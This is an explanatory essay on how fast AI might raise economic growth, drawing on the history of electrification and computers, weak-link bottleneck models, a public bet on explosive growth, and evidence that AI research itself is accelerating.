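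The layout of the factories explains much of the delay. In a typical plant, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of every floor, and leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. The shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. The first factories to adopt electricity kept this arrangement and replaced only the engine. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in the 1890s, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms through the shafts.

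The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They no longer had to arrange machines in rows beneath a shaft, so they could place them in the order materials moved through the plant. Buildings could be lighter and only one storey high, and workers could change one section without shutting down the rest.

David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*, give two main reasons why this took until the 1920s. Power from large central stations did not become cheap enough until around the First World War, and owners saw no profit in scrapping old factories that still worked. Total factor productivity in manufacturing had grown by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades. As firms built new plants in the 1920s, it grew much faster, rising by 76 percent between 1919 and 1929, compared with 22 percent for the private economy as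 a whole. Devine reports that factories produced 64 percent more in 1929 than in 1919 with 5 percent fewer hours of work.

Electricity was only one cause of this. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade earlier, which gave employers a reason to use labour better. High schools were also producing workers who could easily learn new routines. People who expect AI to spread slowly infer from this that AI may be ready long before the other things it needs.

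The same history also shows that change can be faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories used electric power about as widely as American ones. Japan relied entirely on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its factories were more electrified than those in the United States. Many small Japanese weaving workshops went straight from hand looms to electric ones. David and Wright explain that latecomers could avoid the pioneers' mistakes. With AI, most firms are still pioneers, although copying successful software is far cheaper than copying a factory.

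### Computers and the productivity J-curve

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. In *Computer and Dynamo*, David compared computers with electric generators and argued that the productivity gains were late because firms were still at an early stage of reorganising around computers.

Computers and other office machines provided about 1.5 percent of the services that American businesses got from their durable equipment in 1979, and close to 14 percent by 1990. David and Wright judge that computers had spread about as far through the economy by the late 1980s as electricity had through American manufacturing at the beginning of the twentieth century.

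Early personal computers, like the motor in the Taftville basement, changed little about how work was divided up. They made documents look better and gave managers spreadsheets, but many spent part of their time imitating the simple terminals that office staff had used to reach a central mainframe. The gains came later, and the spread of broadband internet added about one percentage point a year to US growth in the late 1990s.

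Economists call this pattern of delay followed by a surge the productivity J-curve, because on a graph measured productivity dips before it climbs, like the letter J. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a day. It buys AI software and takes ten people off production to redesign the work and train the others. Output falls to 90 units from the same 100 employees, so measured productivity drops by 10 percent. The ten are developing a better way of working, which is valuable, but the statistics do not count it as output. When they return to production, the reorganised firm makes 120 units a day. Measured productivity has risen by a third from its lowest point, though the real improvement since the start is 20 percent.

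The J-curve explains why a useful technology might at first seem to achieve little. It cannot show that a surge is coming, because a technology that never produces gains would also begin with disappointing figures. David and Wright make the same point about their comparison of computers with the electric motor. They argue that the motor's history shows that it can be too early to give up on computers, but not when the gains will come or whether they will come at all.

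### How long countries took to adopt earlier technologies

Electricity and computers are only two cases, and historians may have picked them because they make good stories. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. If AI took as long, counting from the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the average country would adopt it in 2067.

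But the average is a poor guide to AI, because it measures how long a technology took to arrive in a country, and chatbots reached much of the world within months. Comin and Hobijn also found that arrival times varied widely between technologies and countries, and that newer technologies arrived sooner.

After a technology reaches lagging countries, their use of it takes longer to catch up with that of leading countries. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito) found that differences between countries in the use of a typical technology shrank by about 4 percent a year, a rate at which a gap takes 17 years to halve. The gaps closed three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for older ones. If this trend continues, AI should spread faster than electricity did, but even another threefold acceleration would leave the process taking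 years.

### Steady growth through earlier revolutions

Earlier technologies did not raise economic growth to a new level, even after they had spread. The averages below come from dividing Devine's figures for US output by census population counts.

| Period | Growth of total output per year | Growth of output per person per year | Some technologies that spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1890–1920 | 3.3% | 1.6% | Electric light, telephones |
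| 1920–1950 | 3.1% | 1.9% | Electrified factories, cars, synthetic fibres, antibiotics |
| 1950–1980 | 3.5% | 2.1% | Computers, jet travel, plastics |

These averages cover a depression and a wartime boom, but they stay close to 2 percent per person. Growth did not speed up for good, although somebody who saw the first electric street lights or the first synthetic fertiliser could reasonably have expected it to. Each new technology seems instead to have sustained growth as the potential of older ones ran out. If AI is the next in the series, it might keep growth near 2 percent when growth would otherwise have fallen.

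The best reply, from Erdil and Besiroglu, is that none of the earlier technologies could replace human labour in general. Their slow spread is good evidence about other technologies that help people work, but it is weaker evidence about one that could replace them.

Steady growth would also do little to protect the owner of a particular technology. Steam's share of American factory power fell from about 80 percent to less than a quarter in thirty years, while economic growth per person hardly changed.

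### Coyle's question about what AI is for

The economist Diane Coyle makes a different objection in the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026). Anthropic had published scenarios in which GDP grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year. Coyle complains that nearly all economic studies of AI examine how much more people could produce with it, and few examine what they would want the extra production for. She argues that growth comes from meeting needs people still have, and that "solved problems are not the drivers of growth".

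Before printing, Europe's scribes produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year. Within fifty years of Gutenberg's first press, printers were producing millions of books annually. Printing makes up only 0.5 percent of British GDP today, though a scribe at the time might have expected it to drive the economy from then on. Electricity generation makes up about 2 percent. In the middle of the nineteenth century, it took three hours of work to pay for an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, it took less than half a second, a fall of more than 20,000-fold. As light became cheaper, people took it for granted and spent their money on other things.

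Coyle expects the same to happen with AI. As machines make some kinds of thinking cheap, more of the economy's value will come from other things, probably trust, personal relationships and handmade goods.

Like Trammell's example of the *Canterbury Tales*, this is a strong argument against assuming that rapid technical progress must produce equally rapid GDP growth, but a weaker argument that people will soon run out of problems for AI to solve. Most people would pay a great deal for a cure for dementia or another decade of healthy life, and Coyle accepts that AI's potential for discovery is immense. Spending also moved away from electricity partly because people wanted things that electricity could not provide without human workers. If AI could provide most of those things too, spending might move from one AI-made product to another until all that people still wanted was human company and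 human workmanship.

Coyle's examples even support one part of the obsolescence claim. The scribes, the lamplighters and the whalers who supplied lamp oil lost their work. A technology that accounts for 2 percent of GDP may already have replaced almost everything it competed with.

### Where the comparison with electricity could fail

If David and Wright are right, American factories waited first for cheap power and then for a chance to replace their old buildings. AI largely avoids the first delay because its users already have phones, computers and network connections, so a company can offer them a new model the day it is ready. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that access is not the same as use, and that instant access has probably made diffusion only slightly faster. About 40 percent of American adults had tried generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, but by the estimate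 Narayanan cites, they used it for at most 3.5 percent of working hours. This is a fair criticism of headline user numbers, but power was expensive for roughly the first three decades of factory electrification, and skipping a delay like that could save more than a little time.

AI may also help install itself, which electric motors could not do. An agent can read a company's manuals, connect its databases and write the software that links a new system to an old one. In 2025 people were still doing much of this work, and OpenAI was sending engineers to help customers such as the tractor maker John Deere. Agents could take over much of it, but they would have more trouble with unwritten knowledge, and hospital managers would still have to decide whether to accept responsibility for what an AI system does.

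The strongest reason to expect faster change is that old firms do not have to adapt if new ones can replace them. American manufacturers made their great gains in the 1920s largely in new plants, and Japan's small workshops had no steam engines to scrap. A company that starts with AI agents doing most of the work has no old routines to undo. In translation, advertising or software, where it needs little more than computers and customers, it could take business from established firms within a few years.

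Other industries are much harder for newcomers to enter. A new airline needs aircraft and licences, and a new hospital needs buildings, staff and the trust of its patients. Air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, despite the obvious drawbacks of not modernising, and no start-up can open a rival service in the same airspace.

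## The case that large gains will be held back by what cannot be automated

Bottlenecks could limit the gains from AI even if every firm adopted it tomorrow, whereas slow adoption only delays them. An airline with perfect software for bookings, prices and timetables still needs aircraft, crews and runway slots, and it cannot carry more passengers than the scarcest of these allows.

The usual example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986 because a rubber booster-rocket seal called an O-ring failed. Thousands of other parts worked but could not make up for the seal. The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, uses the accident to explain weak links, the essential tasks that improve only slowly. Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. But making 17 of a chain's 20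 links infinitely strong may achieve little, because the other three can still break.

### How much a weak link costs

How much a weak link limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one task can replace another. Suppose one task becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others. If the elasticity is 2, firms use about 20 percent more of it, because it can replace some of the expensive tasks. If the elasticity is 0.5, they use only about 5 percent more. When the elasticity is below one, more of one task cannot make up for a lack of another. For example, a restaurant with unlimited free recipes can still serve only as many meals as its cooks can prepare.

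An elasticity of 0.5 makes the arithmetic simple. With two tasks, output follows this equation:

1/Y = a/X + b/Z

Suppose output depends on two tasks according to the equation 1/Y = a/X + b/Z, where Y is output, X and Z are the amounts of the two tasks, and a and b are constants that show how much each task matters. Each fraction's share of the right-hand side equals that task's share of total spending. If X accounts for a share s of spending and AI makes it free and unlimited, a/X falls to zero and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − s of its old value. Output therefore rises to 1/(1 − s) times its old level. Computer engineers know the same formula as Amdahl's law, and use it to work out how much faster a program will run if they speed up only part of it.

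This assumes that workers whose task is automated contribute nothing elsewhere. If they and their equipment move to the remaining tasks, those tasks get 1/(1 − s) times their previous resources. Output then rises by the same factor again, for a total multiple of 1/(1 − s)².

| Share of spending on tasks that AI makes free | Output if workers stay put (before AI = 1) | Output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
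| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

The hundredfold rise at 90 percent is the burst of growth Erdil and Besiroglu describe. The table also shows why bottlenecks matter to the forecasts. If workers do not move to other tasks, automating the first half of the economy only doubles output, while going from 90 to 99 percent multiplies it by ten. Most of the gain comes from the tasks hardest to automate, so it probably comes last.

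The growth rate depends on how quickly AI takes over tasks. Suppose it has already taken over tasks that made up half of spending, and needs another 15 years to reach 90 percent. If displaced workers don't move to the remaining tasks, output rises fivefold over those years, or about 11 percent a year. If they do, it rises 25-fold, or about 24 percent a year. These figures are not forecasts, because nobody has shown that AI can take over so much work in 15 years, and few automated tasks would become completely free.

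Real workers would be somewhere in between. A translator might retrain as a care assistant within months but would need years to become an electrician. The elasticity matters just as much. If it is 0.3, the same 15 years of automation bring growth of 4.7 percent a year if workers stay put, which doubles output, and 16.6 percent if they move, which multiplies it by ten. So two people could agree about what AI will be able to do, and when, and still disagree about whether growth will be explosive.

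### Why computers earn a small share of income

A modern desktop computer has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, yet, as Jones points out, people are not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) considers what someone in 1970 would have predicted if told how cheap computing would become. The American economy went on growing by about 2 percent a year, though mass obsolescence of workers would have been a reasonable guess.

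*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures the share of American private business income that is earned as a return on owning computers. In the late 1990s this share rose from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent. It has since fallen to 3.0 percent, although computers have spread to almost every workplace.

Weak links explain how both can be true. If the elasticity is 0.5 and the price of computing halves, firms buy about 41 percent more of it but spend 29 percent less. Spending can still rise while firms keep finding new tasks for computers, as probably happened in the late 1990s. Once prices fall faster than new uses appear, computing's share shrinks.

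AI might do most of the thinking in the economy and still account for only a small share of income, because most of the money would go to whatever remained scarce. Jones applies the same reasoning to wages. Radiologists earn more today than in 2016 because software has taken over only some of their tasks. Automating three quarters of a job can raise its pay, but Jones expects drivers' wages to fall if AI can do the whole job.

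But a technology can account for a small share of income and still make much else obsolete, as electricity did. The weak-link argument is mainly about how much richer AI can make everyone. It gives no reason to expect an industry to survive if AI can do all of its tasks.

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if AI could do certain kinds of work without limit. Software makes up about 2 percent of GDP, so with an elasticity of 0.5, infinite software would raise GDP by only 2 percent. They then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly everything a person can do remotely with a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP. Making it infinitely productive would raise output by 18 percent with an elasticity of 0.3 and by 50 percent with 0.5, and would more than triple it with 0.75.

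The 18 percent figure is too low because it is based on the assumption that the half of the workforce displaced by AI produces nothing afterward. If those workers all moved into the remaining jobs, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 percent. The calculation also leaves out anything that unlimited thinkers might invent, and people on the fast side of the debate expect most of the gains to come from those inventions.

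### Seventy years of automation

The bottleneck argument is older than current AI systems. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones treated AI as the latest stage of an automation process that runs from the spinning jenny through electricity to computer chips. Jones and Tonetti add measurements. They divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and combine this with official American data on output, labour and capital. The data cover private business from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four narrower industries from 1987 to 2017.

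No official statistics record which tasks machines have taken over, so Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research, an AI tool that looks up sources and writes reports. It listed at least a hundred essential tasks for an industry and estimated the share of each task done by machines at points about ten years apart. By these estimates, machines did a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023.

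In this account, replacing a worker with a machine does not by itself raise productivity, because a firm switches when the two cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps getting better at a task where a person would have improved very little. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in private business, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs.

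They then imagine that automation stopped in 1950. Machines keep improving as fast as they actually did, but only at the tasks they already performed. Tractors, for example, get better at the farm work they did in 1950 but take on no new work. Under this assumption, 87 percent of the growth in total factor productivity (TFP) between 1950 and 2023 disappears. The cause is the same one that reduced computers' share of income. As machines make a fixed set of tasks cheaper, those tasks shrink to almost nothing as a share of costs, so further improvements hardly matter.

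The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If machines took over tasks at half the speed ChatGPT reported, their minimum lead over people drops from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, and Jones and Tonetti give no figure for the lost growth in that case. With ChatGPT's estimates and an elasticity of 0.1 instead of 0.3, the loss is 57 percent. They also have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to find out how much ChatGPT's answers vary.

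The results have changed as the work has progressed. In January 2026, Jones and Tonetti estimated that the machines' lead was five points or more and that freezing automation would have eliminated "essentially all" TFP growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of their February talk, attributes around half of past economic growth to automation. The 87 percent figure comes from the March version. The claim that growth depended on giving machines new tasks is more believable than any of these numbers.

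To look ahead, Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which output pays for research, and research produces machines that can take over more tasks, including some research tasks. They run the model at two speeds.

If AI continues the pattern of the whole private economy since 1950, growth speeds up very slowly and reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. Incomes in 2060 are 13 percent higher than with steady growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks can only ever be done by people. If 3 percent of tasks are of that kind, growth eventually falls towards the rate at which people improve, which Jones and Tonetti assume is half a percent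 a year.

These numbers are also changing. The January version had incomes 19 percent higher in 2060, and Jones's slides from May 2026 lower that figure to 15 percent. For the fast case, the slides show growth of 13 percent a year in 2040.

In the fast case, the simulation begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 percent, about twice the real rate, so it describes an economy in which machines had started improving faster several years ago. It is safer to rely on the simulation's estimate that the explosion takes about forty years from whenever that change begins than on its specific dates.

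Growth reaches double digits within about two decades in this work's fast case, though people often cite the work as evidence against explosive growth. Jones and Tonetti regard their two cases as extremes and expect something in between. Weak links slow the acceleration in both cases. The enormous difference between them comes from how fast machines improve at their tasks, and the history of the computer industry may or may not be a good guide to that.

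Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* also models weak links but gets much faster growth. Its default elasticity works out at about 0.6, and growth reaches 23 percent a year in 2027. Growth usually still accelerates greatly with much tighter bottlenecks. Epoch AI considers the 2027 figure extremely unlikely and has added optional features that slow growth in the model. One accounts for investors' uncertainty, and another for AI developers spending less on research because rivals share the benefits. Assuming weak links therefore doesn't guarantee slow growth, because growth also depends on how fast firms invest and automate.

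### Five assumptions and a bet

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas say they believe an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening. They show that a standard textbook model can produce explosive growth once AI replaces labour. But they consider growth above 10 percent a year extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. They describe the uncertainty as enormous and say they are not making a forecast.

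That baseline is far above the forecast of the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to TFP growth over a decade. The baseline is close to the middle of Anthropic's three published scenarios.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

1. Firms automate quickly across the whole economy, and not only in software and other office work.
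2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates. Their money might go instead to messy jobs that AI cannot do, to services people value for the human contact, or to scarce physical inputs.
3. Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. Cyberattacks and similar incidents involving AI do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research and development, and technology itself improves explosively.

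The five assumptions are not independent. AI that could automate research would probably also help firms automate the rest of their work and defend their networks. Multiplying the probabilities of the assumptions as if they were independent would therefore probably understate the chance that all five are true. If each had a 70 percent chance, for example, the result would be about 17 percent.

Growth also probably does not need all five. Erdil and Besiroglu's model reaches 30 percent a year without any new technology, provided AI workers are cheap enough. Cyberattacks would have to do great damage year after year to cancel out ten percentage points of growth, although Jones reasonably argues that weak links delay AI's benefits but may hasten its dangers, because an attacker needs to break only one link. Companies building chips, robots and power stations could be one another's customers for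 some time, though investors would presumably want consumers to be the final buyers.

The assumption about spending is the hardest to dismiss. As in the examples from Trammell and Coyle, automated goods would make up a shrinking share of GDP as people spent more on other things. For growth to stay in double digits, AI would have to keep automating whatever people bought next.

Moll has bet money on this view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August. Moll staked $40,000 against $10,000 from William MacAskill, whose calculation of a century's progress in a decade is part of the case for fast change. Andrew Ho joined Moll's side with $200,000, against $25,000 each from Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen. MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, American real GDP per person is at least 15 percent above the highest level it had reached a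 year or more earlier. A rebound from a recession would not count, and the population figure would exclude any AI systems that statisticians might include in it.

At odds of four to one, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. MacAskill presumably thinks the chance is higher and Moll that it is lower, though people also make public bets to draw attention to an argument. The result will be limited evidence about the wider dispute, because Moll would win even if growth reached 14 percent, far above the 4 to 5 percent baseline, and MacAskill would lose even if an explosion began in 2034.

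### Replies to the bottleneck argument

A July 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor replies that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from AI systems that can carry what they learn from one task to another. It predicts that robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

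Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may go on doing for several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. The blog replies that by about 2030, AI will be better than people at whichever of these jobs growth depends on. It argues that once human labour is no longer among the remaining weak links, the elasticity stops mattering and growth is limited by other things, such as energy.

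The disagreement is partly about dates. Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when machines can do everything, so good enough robots in 2030 would bring the two accounts much closer. But if energy then became the scarce input, the elasticity would still determine how far cheap robots and AI could make up for the shortage. The blog gives stronger reasons for rapid progress in office work than for its robot forecast, which assumes that the trend in cognitive tasks will carry over to physical ones.

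Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more broadly that nothing in Jones and Tonetti's model is specific to AI, and that an economist of ten years ago would have recognised all its parts. The model assumes that research will keep producing ideas in the same way, but Coey thinks AI may change this by helping scientists to find and combine earlier work and to choose better experiments. The model also treats all ideas alike, so it cannot represent AI research that speeds up further AI research.

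Coey also suggests counting digital workers as a third input besides people and machines. But the model already counts a machine that takes over a worker's task as capital, so adding digital workers would make a difference only if they could do tasks that other machines cannot, or if firms could multiply them much faster than other machines. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is far easier than building a model with them.

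A more serious weakness is that the list of tasks is fixed. Jones and Tonetti told ChatGPT to include only tasks that existed in 1950 and still exist today, so the data leave out every task that firms have eliminated. Steam-powered factories, for example, needed workers to oil the overhead shafts and mend the leather belts, but those jobs disappeared when the factories installed electric motors. Redesigning a whole process can remove a weak link without automating it, as when a restaurant short of waiters lets diners order by phone and collect their own food. Some steps will be harder to remove because laws or customers require them, such as a doctor's signature on a prescription.

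Customers can also avoid a weak link by buying something else. When sound films arrived, cinemas stopped hiring musicians, although no machine could play the violin in front of an audience. If AI tutors cost almost nothing while human teachers became more expensive, some parents would switch even if they thought the human was slightly better. The more readily people switch, the higher the elasticity of substitution in practice, and the less a weak link can hold back total output.

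The evidence on switching is mixed. Over the long run, as factories made goods cheaper, people in rich countries spent a growing share of their income on health care and education, which had become more expensive. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, and it suggests people do not readily accept more television sets in place of medical treatment. They substitute much more easily within a category, as the cinema audiences did. So the effect of AI may depend on whether people see an AI nurse or teacher as a cheaper version of the same service or as a different and inferior one.

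Published estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as an upper limit for the elasticity between tasks, because they already include some automation. They all predate machines that can hold a conversation, and may not apply to such machines.

Jones and Tonetti's model assumes that new ideas improve machines at all tasks together, but Coey usefully suggests that companies have a strong incentive to focus on the tasks that hold everything else back, where inventions would earn the most. A cheap robot hand with a good sense of touch, for example, would be worth far more if software were unlimited than it is today. If bottlenecks persist, better AI will therefore increase the value of technologies that relieve them. AI might still overtake a particular team working on the robot hand, but demand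 for the hand from factories and hospitals would grow.

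## Whether AI progress is speeding up and can feed on itself

Jones and Tonetti's slow and fast cases differ mainly in how quickly machines improve, and AI may now be speeding up that improvement. Companies will probably automate AI research earlier than most other work because it happens almost entirely on computers, a trial run often shows quickly whether an idea helps, and the companies know their own workflows well. But larger budgets or one good idea could also speed up AI progress, so faster progress alone does not show that AI is the cause.

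### Growth in compute and efficiency

AI companies improve their models by buying more compute and using it more efficiently. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Google DeepMind, quantify both. Each year, a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, and investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5-fold a year for a decade. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three to six each year. Multiplying the three rates, using the lower figure for algorithms, gives growth of about elevenfold a year in effective compute, which they round down to ten.

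The gain from algorithms is the hardest part to measure. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, got a lower figure by training small models with the published methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold, or less than twofold a year. But their largest runs used 10^19 operations, a millionth of what a leading model might need, and some methods only help at large scale.

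This division between data and design matters because AI researchers can work out a better design by thinking and testing, whereas better data may have to come from outside the company. But AI can also generate and filter data, so the distinction is not sharp.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that algorithms have contributed more than anything else to recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have typically overestimated the figure. If other companies have had the same experience, a shortage of chips for large training runs would slow AI less than many people assume. It could still slow the search for better algorithms, and Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

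### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

Compute and efficiency are inputs, so they don't measure how good the resulting models are. One measure of quality is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. The model gives a probability to every possible next piece of text, and the loss is low if it gave a high probability to the piece that came next.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the losses of the company's models on a sample of its own code. According to a summary by overfeed.news (*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post*, 2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that the models gave to the correct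 next piece of code rose from 37 percent to 40 percent and then to 47 percent.

The record of pretraining loss covers 13 models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to it, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

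This is surprising because loss normally gets harder to reduce. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) describes how loss usually falls as a power of model size, data and compute. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute cuts loss by 10 percent. Loss then goes from 1.00 to 0.90, 0.81 and 0.73, so each tenfold increase lowers it by less than the one before. If compute grows at a steady rate, loss should therefore fall gradually more slowly.

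The jump may have come simply from OpenAI fixing its problems with pretraining, applying a backlog of human ideas and then using computing power it had been unable to exploit. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better on this measure than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Part of the sevenfold figure therefore reflects an unusually slow baseline. From GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76, loss fell by about 0.06 a year on average, and the recent pace is less than three times that.

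The measurement could also be wrong. OpenAI concedes that the code sample is small, and a change in how the models divide text into pieces may have shifted some scores. The two accounts lead to different predictions. If OpenAI was catching up, the decline should slow once the backlog runs out, but Pachocki thinks it is conceivable that many new pretraining advances will come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

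Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which developers reward a model for good answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that, among models anyone can download, those with equal loss still improve about half as fast as the best ones do. Broad capability indices also show no break in early 2026 to match the one in loss. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesize that loss and capability diverge because models differ in how well they use extra output, such as longer reasoning.

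### Longer tasks and higher scores

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the horizon at first doubled about every seven months, but has doubled about every three since 2024. They calculate that if the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI systems will complete tasks that take a person several months.

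The time horizon is better evidence of what agents can sometimes do than of how much work a company can hand over to them. An agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, and most of the test tasks have answers that a computer can score. METR's *Notes* list a March 2026 test in which software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code that had passed the automatic tests.

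Another measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines scores from many tests into one number. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The speedup began at about the time companies introduced models trained to reason at length. Three of the four measures Epoch AI examined showed such an acceleration. The fourth did not, and Epoch AI suggests this is because it allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, a setting that recent training has not focused on.

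METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines the cause most closely. A small team spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main result. Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

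The 80 percent is a judgement, and outsiders can hardly check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger nostalgebraist offers a simpler explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that to coding agents, which were not good enough yet. Anthropic's doubling came in late 2025. If Anthropic simply benefited from the same training method later, each company has sped up once and the industry as a whole has not accelerated twice.

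METR's evidence on compute does not rule out a one-off gain from a new training method, because that gain would not come from compute either. In 2027, a one-off gain would leave Anthropic at its new pace, while a feedback loop would make it faster still. Mowshowitz (2026) emphasises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

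### How the loop would work

Better AI systems can do more AI research, which produces still better systems. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error, while leading companies employ only thousands of human researchers. They base this on OpenAI's capacity to generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and on tests in which models used about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a person up to a working day. No AI can yet replace an expert researcher, and one that could might cost more to run.

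Whether this loop speeds up or fades depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists use an equation of the same form as the one in MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation:

growth rate of software = constant × E^λ × A^−β

E is research effort, and A is now the level of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of compute can do. As before, λ is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, and a larger β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly. The ratio of the two is the returns to research effort:

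r = λ/β

The value r is the number of times that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes software double. MacAskill and Moorhouse's exponents of 0.75 and 2.4 give an r of about 0.3 for technology in general.

If AI does all the research and compute stays fixed, doubling software efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, r is above one and growth speeds up. If λ is smaller, growth slows down because the extra researchers cannot keep up with the growing difficulty of research.

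The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes six months.

| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.4, β = 0.5 (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd doubling | 5.0 months | 6.4 months |
| 5th doubling | 3.0 months | 7.9 months |
| 11th doubling | 1.1 months | 12 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 31 months | 84 months |

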